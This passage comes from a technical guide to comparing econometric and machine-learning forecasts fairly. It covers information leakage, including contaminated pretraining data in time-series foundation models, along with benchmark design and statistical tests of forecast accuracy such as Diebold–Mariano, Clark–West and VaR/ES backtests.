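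For longer horizons, the user can replace the left-hand side with the average variance over the next 5 or 22 days. Kilic instead forecasts volatility on the single day 5 or 22 days ahead, a noisier target, so errors from the two designs are not comparable.

### Why daily GARCH is an unequal opponent

Suppose that a share's variance has been at its long-run level of 1 for a month. Today the share rises sharply, falls back and closes where it opened, with a realized variance of 9. Because the daily return is zero, the GARCH example's forecast for tomorrow falls to 0.92, while the HAR example's forecast rises to 4.45. The forecasts differ because only the HAR model uses intraday data, not because either model is more sophisticated.

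Intraday data gives a network the same advantage over GARCH even if the network has learned nothing complicated. It should therefore be compared with a well-estimated HAR and a well-estimated Realized GARCH that have access to the same extra predictors. One such predictor is the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from S&P 500 options. In Audrino and Chassot's test, adding the VIX to the least-squares HAR raised the model's share under squared error from 62 to 89 percent.

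Restricting the network's inputs to daily returns removes only part of the imbalance. A network trained on realized variance still learns from a far more precise target than the squared returns to which GARCH is fitted. To isolate the value of the network, one can train it on squared returns instead, or regress realized variance on the GARCH forecast within the training window and use the adjusted forecast as the benchmark.

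Where intraday prices are unavailable, the day's high and low still help. If $H_t$ and $L_t$ are the logarithms of these prices, a simple estimate of the variance is

$$\frac{(H_t-L_t)^2}{4\log2}.$$

On the day described above, a range of 3 percent would give a variance estimate of 3.2, despite the zero return. In Andersen and Bollerslev's simulations, the range was about as accurate as realized variance from two- or three-hour returns. Clements and Preve used the range in a weighted HAR to forecast the realized variance of the S&P 500. Its QLIKE loss was 11 percent higher than that of the standard HAR with intraday data one day ahead, but 11 percent lower 22 days ahead. A logarithmic HAR with intraday data beat the range-based model at both horizons. Many datasets that lack intraday prices include the daily high and low, so a range-based HAR is a useful benchmark beside GARCH.

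## Setting up a fair comparison without leaked information

A machine-learning model can beat a well-estimated VAR, GARCH or HAR simply because it used information that nobody had at the forecast origin. Forecasters call this leakage. It is usually accidental, and its results look like those of an unusually good model. The best protection is to settle the design in a fixed order, much as Chen and Wang recommend, before any test results exist:

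1. Fix the target, the horizons and the information set.
2. Choose the benchmarks.
3. Split the data by date.
4. Tune every model on data from before the test period.
5. Refit the models on a stated schedule.
6. Save every forecast before scoring it.

### The target and the information set

The definition of the target strongly affects the size of the errors. Chen and Wang forecast the annualized change in prices in a single month, and their inflation errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points. Stock and Watson forecast averages over several quarters, and their errors were below 1 point. Much of the difference comes from the noise in single months and from the pandemic, not from the models.

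Each forecast should use only data that had been published by the forecast date. US consumer prices for December come out in January, whereas the federal funds rate is available daily, so a forecast dated 31 December that uses December's inflation has an unfair advantage. One check is to delay every input by one more period. If a large gain in accuracy at the shortest horizon disappears, the model probably depended on figures that were not yet out.

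Revised data cause a less obvious form of leakage. A data vintage is a dataset as published on a given date, and later vintages include corrections based on reports that arrived afterwards. Carriero and colleagues cite evidence that a typical revision changes estimates of US GDP growth by more than one percentage point at an annual rate. They also cite a 2018 study by Eric Ghysels and colleagues, in which macroeconomic variables predicted bond returns much less well when real-time data replaced revised data.

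Revised data can make a comparison unfair even when every model receives the same data. An AR(1) uses one revised number, while a large network may use a hundred and so probably gains more from the corrections. Researchers can address this by using an archive of data vintages, such as the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED, and stating which release counts as the outcome. Volatility comparisons largely avoid the problem because exchanges rarely revise prices.

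### Benchmarks with equal inputs

Chen and Wang advise including a naive forecast, a single-series autoregression and a suitably regularized VAR as benchmarks. The user should commit to these before seeing any scores, because it is easy to pick a weak benchmark afterwards. A benchmark that changes from table to table is a warning sign, as is an unrestricted VAR with twelve lags and no explanation.

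Equal inputs matter as much here as when comparing GARCH with models that use intraday data. Running the comparison with and without the new model's extra inputs shows how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the method.

### Splitting by date

The user divides the data by date into a training period to estimate the models, a validation period to choose their settings and a test period for the final comparison. A random split, which is common elsewhere in machine learning, fails when targets overlap. Total inflation over the next twelve months shares eleven of those months with the target for the next forecast origin. Even if monthly changes were pure noise, the average of two neighbouring targets would explain 92 percent of the variance of the target between them. A flexible model can exploit this if it receives the date or any slow-moving input that reveals the date.

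Overlap also matters at the boundary of a chronological split. A training example with origin $s$ and horizon $h$ is usable at date $t$ only if

$$s+h\le t.$$

For a direct twelve-month model fitted in December 2019, the last usable origin is December 2018. Keeping every origin up to November 2019 would put eleven outcomes from 2020 into the training data, including the collapse in April. This error leaks more outcomes at longer horizons, so a gain that grows steadily with the horizon is worth checking for leakage.

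Preprocessing, such as scaling, filling gaps or extracting principal components, leaks information when the user applies it to the full sample before splitting. Scaling by a full-sample mean usually does little damage, but smoothing can do severe damage. Suppose daily returns are pure noise and the user replaces each one with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Today's smoothed value then includes a third of tomorrow's return and explains 33 percent of the variance in tomorrow's return. If the model also receives the raw returns for today and yesterday, it can calculate tomorrow's return exactly. Methods that decompose a whole series into trends and cycles before the split have the same flaw.

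The remedy is to fit every preprocessing step within the training window. Many mistakes of this kind can be caught with a placebo run, in which the user puts simulated noise through the whole procedure. Any clear gain over a constant forecast must then come from a leak. This test cannot detect leaks from revised data or contaminated pretraining.

### Tuning, refitting and saving

Every model should be tuned on the same validation period with comparable effort. An AR has few settings, so comparable effort does not require equal numbers of trials. But if a user searches hundreds of network designs and leaves the VAR at its default lag length, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

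A wide search also makes the winner look better than it is. If 192 models are equally good and their validation scores have independent errors of 3 percent, the best one will appear about 8 percent better than its true accuracy. Scores from the test period avoid this bias only if that period was not used to choose the model. A chosen setting at the edge of the range tried is another sign of poor tuning, because it suggests that the range may have been too narrow.

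The user should set the refitting dates and window type at the validation stage. All models should follow the same schedule unless that would take too much computation, and the user should report any difference. Inputs must keep updating between refits. A common mistake is to fit a GARCH model once and make every test forecast from that single origin. The forecasts then settle at the long-run variance whatever happens in the market, so their plot is nearly flat after a few months.

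Saving each forecast with its origin, horizon and model version lets a reader recalculate the results with another loss function or benchmark. Failed runs need to be recorded too, because leaving out the months in which a model failed makes the model look better than it is. Unequal numbers of forecasts across models at the same horizon are often a sign of such omissions.

### Pretraining data that contain the test outcomes

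Even with a careful split, a comparison is unfair if a pretrained model's training data included the test outcomes. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6 percent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of these models. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data appear under different names and at different frequencies. In documented cases, leakage improved test scores by more than 50 percent.

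Leakage directly affects macroeconomic comparisons. In a 2025 study, Carriero and colleagues tested five pretrained models on FRED-MD, a database of more than a hundred monthly US series. The listed training data for three of the models, including the most accurate, contained many of those series.

A model can also benefit from training on other series that moved with the test series over the same period. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on the DAX, the German share index, through the 2020 crash and then forecasts the S&P 500 over the same months. If the two indices' daily returns have a correlation of 0.8, one explains 64 percent of the other's variance on the same day. The model's advantage would be smaller than this suggests, because it would first have to match the recent history to the right date. But genuine forecasts of daily returns explain almost none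 of the variance, so even a small advantage would distort the comparison.

Chen and Wang point out that training on the target's earlier history is legitimate, since a VAR does the same. Information leaks when a model is exposed to outcomes after the forecast origin.

### Remedies for pretrained models

The most convincing remedy is to test a model only on outcomes that postdate its training data, but this leaves very short samples. If training ended in June 2025, a monthly comparison through November 2026 has 17 one-month forecasts, and an RMSFE from 17 independent normal errors has a standard error of about 17 percent. Daily volatility data accumulate much faster but may still cover only one set of market conditions. The test also relies on the developer's statement of when training ended.

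Developers can instead exclude the test data from pretraining. *FinCast* (2025) introduces a foundation model for financial series and excludes all 3,632 of its test series from pretraining. It reports mean squared errors 20 percent lower on average than those of earlier models. The exclusion prevents direct overlap, but data on other assets traded on the same dates can still carry information about the test series.

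Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, pretrained the foundation model Moirai again on a corpus that excluded their test data. The original Moirai scored better than the new version on most of the affected datasets, and its advantage grew with the forecast length. This experiment measures the effect of direct overlap well, but few users can afford to repeat it, and it does not remove series that are correlated with the test data.

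Private test sets make direct copying less likely, but they do not prove that the training and test data are separate, because a private series may closely follow a public one. Live competitions, in which participants submit forecasts before the outcomes exist, avoid both problems but take years to produce a long record. Comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining, as Chen and Wang suggest, measures what pretraining adds, but the gain may still come from leakage. Pretraining on simulated series and fine-tuning on data vintages, as with MACROCAST, keeps later outcomes out of the training data, although its designers knew the history when they chose the simulations.

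### A worked case with US data

Chen and Wang's three-variable example shows how much can go wrong even in a careful comparison. They used revised monthly data from 1960 to 2024 to forecast inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They compared a direct LASSO with two small transformers that had no external pretraining. One transformer took each month as a separate input, while the other grouped the months into patches of twelve. They first estimated the models on data to December 2014, then chose settings using forecasts from 49 monthly origins, from December 2014 to December 2018. All the validation outcomes were available by December 2019, when the test began.

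| Model | Settings tried | Average relative RMSFE, 2020–2024 | Average relative RMSFE, 2021–2024 | RMSFE, interest rate, 1 month | RMSFE, inflation, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LASSO | 9 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| Unpatched transformer | 3 | 0.926 | 0.896 | 0.25 | 5.22 |
| Patched transformer | 192 | 0.987 | 1.052 | 0.63 | 4.20 |

The patched transformer had the lower validation loss, 0.255 against 0.303, but the higher average error in the test, partly because the two stages used different criteria. The validation loss was the mean squared error, with each variable's errors divided by that variable's standard deviation in the initial training data. The test score was the average of twelve RMSFEs, each relative to a no-change forecast.

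The two criteria weight interest-rate errors very differently. If the interest rate has a standard deviation of 3.5 points and the no-change forecast has an RMSFE of 0.25 one month ahead, the patched model's error of 0.63 raises its average relative RMSFE by 0.13 compared with the unpatched model. Under the validation criterion, the same errors would worsen its score by only 0.002, because 0.63 is small relative to 3.5. The search could therefore favour a model that improved the forecasts of inflation and production but forecast the interest rate poorly.

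The patched model beat the unpatched one at every horizon for inflation and production, but did worse at every horizon for the interest rate. A likely reason is that it forecast levels, while the other two models forecast the change from the latest value. The patched model also differed in several other ways, so the results cannot isolate the effect of patching.

The search may also have contributed, because the best of 192 settings benefits more from luck than the best of three. The 49 monthly origins overlap and cover only about four independent one-year periods, none of which included a recession. The ranking of the three models stays the same when 2020 is left out of the scoring, so the pandemic does not explain it.

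Chen and Wang had also already seen the original models' 2020–2024 test results when they decided to search for a better transformer. They did not use the new test scores to choose settings, but the earlier results could still have influenced which designs they tried. They acknowledge that the reused period is not a confirmatory test. Such a test would need data from 2025 onwards.

LASSO's win is therefore informative but not decisive. The search covered nine settings and selected the largest penalty and lag length tested, so a wider search might have improved the result further. The no-change benchmark is also weak for noisy monthly growth rates. If monthly growth rates were uncorrelated, forecasting their average would give a relative RMSFE of 0.71.

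### The Office of Financial Research's open benchmark

Differences in data preparation can distort a comparison as much as differences in tuning. Two researchers may start with the same bond prices, delete different ones as unreliable and reach different conclusions about the same model. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving every method identical data. The project comes from the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury body that monitors financial stability.

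The benchmark has 25 datasets covering shares, bonds, currencies, commodities, credit derivatives, options, funding markets and banks. The researchers cleaned each dataset following a standard academic paper on that market. According to the course page *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository (FTSFR)*, they checked the cleaned data by reproducing key tables from those papers. They then compared twelve methods that forecast each series from its own past values.

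The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) groups its results by type of data. For each group, the table gives the out-of-sample R², relative to a historical average, across all combinations of method and dataset.

| Data | Median, classical | Median, hybrid | Median, deep learning | Mean, classical | Mean, hybrid | Mean, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
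| Basis spreads | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Returns | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Other series | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

A basis spread is the gap between two prices that would be equal if traders could always borrow freely, such as the price of a Treasury bond and the price implied by its futures contract. These spreads have recurring patterns, including pressure at the end of each quarter, and the newer methods forecast them best. The improvement over classical methods in the Office's table is smaller than the doubling of predictive accuracy the Office describes. Median R² rises from 0.57 to 0.62, and deep learning's median absolute error, scaled by that of a naive forecast, is 29 percent lower.

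Measured by R², no family of methods beat the historical average at forecasting returns, and the newer methods had the worst average scores, which suggests occasional large failures. For the other series, mostly bank and intermediary indicators, the hybrids did best and deep learning was less reliable than the classical methods on average.

Information can leak even when every method uses the same data. For example, a cleaning rule that deletes a price because the next day's price reverses it uses future information. The twelve methods also include TimesFM, a pretrained model, so its training data need to be checked for leakage too. Because the comparison covers only single-series forecasts of levels and returns, it provides little evidence about VARs or about GARCH forecasts of variance.

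### GIFT-Eval's rule for slow models

Aksu and colleagues' GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks from seven fields, is a common source of claims that foundation models beat statistical ones. It gives statistical models one day to finish each dataset. If a model runs out of time, GIFT-Eval replaces its result with that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. The published score for a slow statistical model can therefore include results from the seasonal naive forecast.

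Chen and Wang recalculated the scores from files dated July 2026. They divided each model's loss by the seasonal naive loss and took the geometric mean over all 97 tasks. Automatic ARIMA, which selects its own lags and differencing, scored 0.912, while the foundation model Chronos-2 scored 0.485. Each task where the seasonal naive forecast replaced ARIMA's counts as exactly 1 in ARIMA's average. If 30 tasks had timed out, ARIMA's average on the other 67 would be 0.875. Its average on completed tasks would match Chronos-2's score only if about 85 of the 97 tasks were substitutions. Substitution is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap, but its exact effect can't be calculated from the archived files because they don't identify the substituted tasks.

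Other rules put some older methods at a disadvantage. The statistical models use at most 1,000 observations per series, while Aksu and colleagues tried input lengths of up to 8,000 for Moirai. Some neural baselines produce only a point forecast, which the scoring treats as a distribution with no spread. For normally distributed outcomes, even a perfect median forecast would have a loss about 29 percent higher than that of the true distribution at GIFT-Eval's nine quantile levels.

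The five statistical baselines all forecast one series at a time, and none is a VAR or a GARCH model. A user who wants to compare a foundation model with VAR and GARCH has to add them, report any time-outs separately and compare accuracy on the tasks that every model completed.

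## Scoring forecasts and testing whether a difference is real

A loss function turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, which is lower for better forecasts. A model's score is its average loss over the test period. Two reasonable loss functions can rank the same models differently, and a small gap between two scores may be due to chance.

### Means, quantiles and whole distributions

Forecasts should be scored with a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the quantity the user wants, such as the mean or the median. If an outcome is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of 3, the mean, while expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 0, the median. Squared error therefore suits a VAR, which forecasts the conditional mean. A network trained to minimize absolute error is at a disadvantage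 when it is scored by squared error.

For a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the matching loss is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss:

$$\tau\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,0).$$

When $\tau=0.9$, the loss is 0.9 if the outcome is one unit above the forecast $q$ and 0.1 if it is one unit below. Raising $q$ slightly increases the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit if the outcome is below $q$ and reduces it by $\tau$ per unit if the outcome is above. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below $q$ with probability $\tau$. Carriero and colleagues train MACROCAST on the sum of this loss over nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, so the training loss does not assess quantiles in the outer 10 percent of either tail.

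The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It is twice the average quantile loss over all levels, or equivalently

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\left(F(x)-1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx,$$

where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and the indicator $1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the units of the variable and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single point.

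The log score is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, and it is far more sensitive to overconfidence than the CRPS. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome ten standard deviations away, the CRPS is 9.4 and the log score is 50.9. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, reports an example from forecasts of US GDP growth four quarters ahead. The point forecasts of DeepAR, a recurrent network, were about as accurate as an autoregression's, with a relative RMSFE of 0.99, but its predictive distributions were much worse than those of an autoregression with changing volatility. DeepAR's average log score was 1.27, compared with −3.05 for that benchmark, which means that it gave the actual outcomes about 1/75 as much density on a geometric average.

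### Variance forecasts when the outcome is noisy

For a variance forecast $h$ and a measured outcome $x$, such as realized variance, QLIKE is

$$\text{QLIKE}=\frac{x}{h}-\log\frac{x}{h}-1.$$

If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a QLIKE loss of about 0.31 and a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 2 has a QLIKE loss of about 0.19 and a squared error of 1. The forecast that is too high is therefore better by QLIKE but worse by squared error. An investor who adjusts a position to the volatility forecast would also prefer the high one. In the utility measure that Kilic uses, a perfect forecast is worth 4 percent of wealth, a forecast of twice the outcome is worth 3.7 percent, and a forecast of half the outcome is worth 3.3 percent.

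Some papers drop the terms that do not involve the forecast and report $\log h+x/h$. This shorter version ranks models identically, but percentage gains computed from it are meaningless. In the example, the ratio of the two losses is 0.63 in the full version and 0.91 in the short one, and the 0.91 would change if returns were in decimals.

The measured outcome is a noisy stand-in, or proxy, for the true variance. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which losses still rank forecasts correctly on average. He calls a loss robust if any unbiased proxy gives the same ranking by expected loss as the true variance would. Under mild technical conditions, a loss is robust if and only if it has the form

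$$\tilde C(h)+B(x)+C(h)(x-h),$$

where $C$ is a decreasing function and $\tilde C$ is its integral. The forecast and the proxy interact only through $C(h)x$, which is linear in $x$, so noise in an unbiased proxy averages out. Whatever noise adds through $B(x)$ is the same for every forecast. Setting $C(h)=-2h$ gives squared error and $C(h)=1/h$ gives QLIKE. Patton also proves that squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the forecast error, and QLIKE the only one that depends solely on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

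Under other losses, a biased forecast scores best. The table gives the forecast, as a multiple of the true variance, that minimizes each expected loss when returns are normal and the variance is constant within the day.

| Loss | Proxy: squared daily return | Proxy: 78 five-minute returns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of volatility | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of log variance | 0.28 | 0.99 |
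| Absolute error of variance | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Squared percentage error, $(x/h-1)^2$ | 3.00 | 1.03 |

Researchers often score forecasts with absolute errors or logarithms so that a few extreme days don't dominate the result. When squared daily returns are the proxy for the true variance, a model that forecasts less than half the true variance can then score better than one that forecasts it exactly. Good intraday data remove most of this distortion in this simple setting, but it can be larger when volatility is erratic within the day.

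A robust loss guarantees only that the true variance beats any other forecast on average. Two imperfect forecasts can still rank differently under different robust losses, as Patton found with 2,500 daily forecasts for IBM shares. He compared a 60-day moving average of squared returns with RiskMetrics, which gives recent squared returns more weight. RiskMetrics had the lower QLIKE loss, and the difference was significant when realized variance was the proxy. The moving average had the lower squared error, but not significantly. QLIKE penalizes a 20 percent overprediction equally in calm and turbulent markets. Under squared error, the same percentage mistake counts 400 times as much when the variance is 20 as when it is 1, so a few crisis days can decide the ranking.

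### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the benchmark's loss minus the new model's loss for forecast $t$, so a positive value favours the new model. The test uses the average difference $\bar d$ over $T$ forecasts. If $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1T\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac kT\right)\gamma_k\right]\approx\frac{\omega^2}{T},\qquad \omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

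The long-run variance, $\omega^2$, exceeds the ordinary variance $\gamma_0$ if good and bad spells persist. Dividing the average by its estimated standard error gives

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt T}.$$

If the two models' expected losses are equal, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, provided that the loss differences are stationary and the dependence between them fades as they get further apart in time. The forecast errors need not be normal, and the two models' errors may be correlated.

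Consider 100 forecasts with a mean loss difference of 0.05 and a long-run standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.04, so the statistic is 1.25, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. If the benchmark's average loss is 1, the new model could be anything from 3 percent worse to 13 percent better. For the same average difference to reach 1.96, the test would need

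$$\left(\frac{1.96\times0.40}{0.05}\right)^2\approx246$$

forecasts. Even then, a true advantage of 0.05 would produce a significant result only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 500 forecasts, or 42 years of monthly data.

Ignoring autocorrelation would make this result look significant. If the differences have an ordinary standard deviation of 0.25 and follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.44, their long-run standard deviation is 0.40. Using 0.25 instead would raise the t-statistic from 1.25 to 2.0.

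### Long horizons and few forecasts

Diebold and Mariano estimated the long-run variance from autocovariances up to lag $h-1$ because errors of optimal $h$-step forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that lag. For one-step forecasts this rule includes no lags, which is often too few. In Goulet Coulombe's comparison of professional forecasters with an autoregression, the loss differences for one-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts had a first autocorrelation of 0.60. If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, leaving out the lags makes the t-statistic twice as large as it should be. Volatility clustering causes the same problem in daily data.

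The usual small-sample correction comes from a 1997 paper by David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and takes critical values from a Student-t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. In the example above, the corrected statistic is 1.24 for one-step forecasts. For twelve-step forecasts with the same mean and estimated long-run variance, it is 1.11.

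The correction does not help when the estimated variance is negative, which can happen because the rule gives every included autocovariance full weight. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated six-step forecasts and obtained negative estimates about 20 percent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 percent with eight. Counting these cases as significant produces far too many false discoveries. The Bartlett method keeps the estimate positive by giving distant lags less weight, but the estimate can still be imprecise.

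*Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) adjusts the critical value for this imprecision. With 128 forecasts and a Bartlett bandwidth of five, the 5 percent threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.08. The paper's formula gives 2.87 for 40 forecasts and a bandwidth of 12. Higher thresholds make real differences harder to detect, but 40 overlapping forecasts contain little information anyway. Coroneo and Iacone also consider an estimator based on the low-frequency cycles in the loss differences, which performed best overall for multi-step forecasts in Harvey and colleagues' simulations. When they applied these methods to US professional forecasts from 1987 to 2016, part of the forecasters' apparent advantage over a random walk disappeared. *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2024) extends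 the approach to forecasts of whole distributions.

### When one model contains the other

An AR(1) is a special case of a VAR(1) in which the other variables' coefficients are zero, so econometricians say that the VAR nests the AR(1). If those coefficients really are zero, the VAR still estimates them, which adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2006) point out in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that the VAR's expected squared error is then higher than the AR(1)'s, even though the two models are identical at their true coefficients.

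Let $f_1$ and $e_1$ be the small model's forecast and error, and $f_2$ and $e_2$ the large model's. Since $e_2=e_1-(f_2-f_1)$,

$$e_2^2=e_1^2-2e_1(f_2-f_1)+(f_2-f_1)^2.$$

If the small model is correct, its error is unpredictable apart from estimation noise, and the middle term averages about zero. The final term is then the expected penalty for estimating unnecessary coefficients. Clark and West subtract it from the large model's squared error and test whether the average of

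$$e_1^2-\left[e_2^2-(f_1-f_2)^2\right]$$

is positive. They recommend standard normal critical values, which is an approximation. The test is one-sided, so the 5 percent threshold is 1.645.

Suppose the small model has a mean squared error of 1.00, the large model 1.02, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.06. The adjusted difference is 1.00 − (1.02 − 0.06) = 0.04, which favours the large model although its forecasts were less accurate. With enough observations, this difference could be statistically significant. A significant Clark–West test alongside a relative RMSFE above one is therefore evidence that the extra variables contain useful information, but not that the larger model should replace the smaller one.

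The information may still help in a combined forecast. The adjusted difference equals $2e_1(e_1-e_2)$, which is twice the quantity Harvey and colleagues use to test whether one forecast encompasses another, that is, whether adding the second forecast to the first brings no improvement. In the example, the best combination gives the large model a weight of one-third and has a mean squared error of 0.993.

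The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test is unreliable when one model nests the other and the estimation sample is large. If the larger model's extra coefficients are zero, the two forecasts become almost identical, so the average loss difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not be normally distributed. The same can happen when models overlap without nesting, such as two networks that both reduce to an AR(1) when their other inputs are useless. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) removes the need to check for this problem in advance by adding a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the statistic.

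### Testing a method or a model

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches to inference. Kenneth West's approach, developed in 1996, concerns how accurate forecasts would be if the models' true coefficients were known. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's 2006 approach concerns the accuracy of forecasts made with estimated coefficients, and it includes the estimation window and the way of choosing lags in the forecasting method being tested.

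The distinction matters in the earlier two-variable example, where the VAR was the true model but, by the rule of thumb, the AR(1) forecast the first variable better with fewer than about 60 observations. A Clark–West result showing that the second variable has predictive value would be correct, and so would a Giacomini–White result favouring the AR(1) with a 40-observation window. Someone choosing a method for next month's forecast needs the Giacomini–White result.

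In its simplest form, the Giacomini–White test uses the same statistic as the Diebold–Mariano test. It allows nested models because estimation error does not vanish when the estimation window has a limited length. An expanding window does not meet this condition, so the test is easier to justify with a rolling window. A conditional version tests whether information available at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. A user might find, for example, that a network's advantage over a VAR depends on current volatility.

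Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected to much of this literature. He and Mariano had designed their test to compare forecasts, and he argued that researchers who want to compare models have simpler and more compelling methods that use the full sample. Holding back part of the data loses information, and a model can forecast best over a short test period by luck. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because data on such forecasts are scarce.

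Diebold's objection is strongest when someone uses a forecasting contest to decide whether money helps explain inflation, and weaker when the user only wants to choose a forecasting method. Full-sample criteria such as BIC also have no obvious equivalent for a pretrained network whose effective number of parameters is unknown. A significant Diebold–Mariano result in the network's favor is evidence that it forecast more accurately than the benchmark over the test period, but not that it describes the economy correctly.

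### Choosing the best of many models

Searching many models for a significant result is called data snooping. If 20 models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark and their results are independent, the chance that at least one beats it in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. A t-statistic of 2.3 has a p-value of about 0.01 for a model chosen in advance, but about 0.19 for the best of 20 independent models.

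Competing forecasts are usually correlated, so the correct adjustment is smaller but harder to calculate. White's reality check, published in 2000, estimates it by bootstrap:

1. Calculate each model's average gain over the benchmark and record the largest.
2. Resample blocks of dates with replacement, using the same dates for every model to preserve the correlations.
3. Subtract each model's original average gain from its resampled average gain, and record the largest result.
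4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that exceed the original one.

The null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The subtraction treats every model as exactly as good as the benchmark, including models that are plainly worse, so adding poor but erratic models makes it harder to detect a good one. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each gain by its standard error and stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. With 100 forecasts, his rule removes the influence of models with t-statistics below about −1.75.

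A model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, needs no benchmark. The user tests whether all models have equal expected loss, removes the worst if the test rejects equality, and repeats until the test no longer rejects. At the 5 percent level, the remaining set contains the best model with a probability of at least about 95 percent in large samples. The remaining models may still differ in accuracy, because a short or noisy test sample may eliminate almost none of them. A network's inclusion in a remaining set of twelve models is therefore weak evidence in its favor.

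None of these procedures can correct for models that the researcher tried on the test data but left out of the paper, or for what other researchers have tried on the same popular dataset.

### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

A bank often needs a threshold for large losses more than a variance forecast. The 1 percent Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the threshold that returns should fall below on 1 percent of days. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average return on those days. If returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent, the VaR is −2.33 percent and the ES is −2.67 percent.

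A day on which the return falls below the VaR is an exception. Paul Kupiec's 1995 test checks whether exceptions occur at the right rate. With $x$ exceptions in $T$ days and a target rate $p$, the statistic is

$$2\left[x\log\frac{x}{Tp}+(T-x)\log\frac{1-x/T}{1-p}\right],$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. Over 500 days, a 1 percent VaR should have five exceptions. Nine give a statistic of 2.6 and ten give 3.9, compared with a 5 percent critical value of 3.84. Two years of data therefore cannot reject a model whose exceptions occur almost twice as often as they should.

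The timing of exceptions matters too. A VaR that never changes may have the correct rate of exceptions over ten years and still be exceeded repeatedly in one crisis. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test also checks whether an exception is more likely the day after another one. At longer horizons, overlapping returns share days, so one large loss can cause several exceptions in a row. Kilic therefore applies the tests only to non-overlapping periods. Twenty years contain about 230 separate 22-day periods, so the expected number of exceptions at the 1 percent level is two or three, which is too few for a useful test.

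Passing a coverage test does not make one model better than another. To rank models, the user needs a loss, but no loss function is minimized by the correct ES alone. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that suitable losses do exist for VaR and ES together. For a return $r$, a VaR forecast $v$ and an ES forecast $e$, both negative, at tail probability $\alpha$, the version that Kilic uses is

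$$L=-\frac{1\{r\le v\}(v-r)}{\alpha e}+\frac ve+\log(-e)-1.$$

In the normal example, the correct 1 percent forecasts have an average loss of 0.98. Doubling both forecasts raises it to 1.55 and halving them raises it to 4.70, so the loss penalizes underestimating risk much more than overestimating it. The average depends heavily on rare days. With the correct forecasts, a return of −4 percent has a loss of 64, whereas any day without an exception has a loss of 0.85. A Diebold–Mariano test on this loss may therefore need many years of data to distinguish two good models.

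The method of turning volatility forecasts into VaR also affects which errors the score can detect. Kilic divides past returns by the model's volatility forecasts, takes a low quantile of the results and multiplies it by the latest forecast. If a model always forecasts half the true volatility, the error cancels and the VaR is unchanged. The VaR comparison therefore tests whether forecasts track changes in risk, while QLIKE also penalizes forecasts with the wrong average level.

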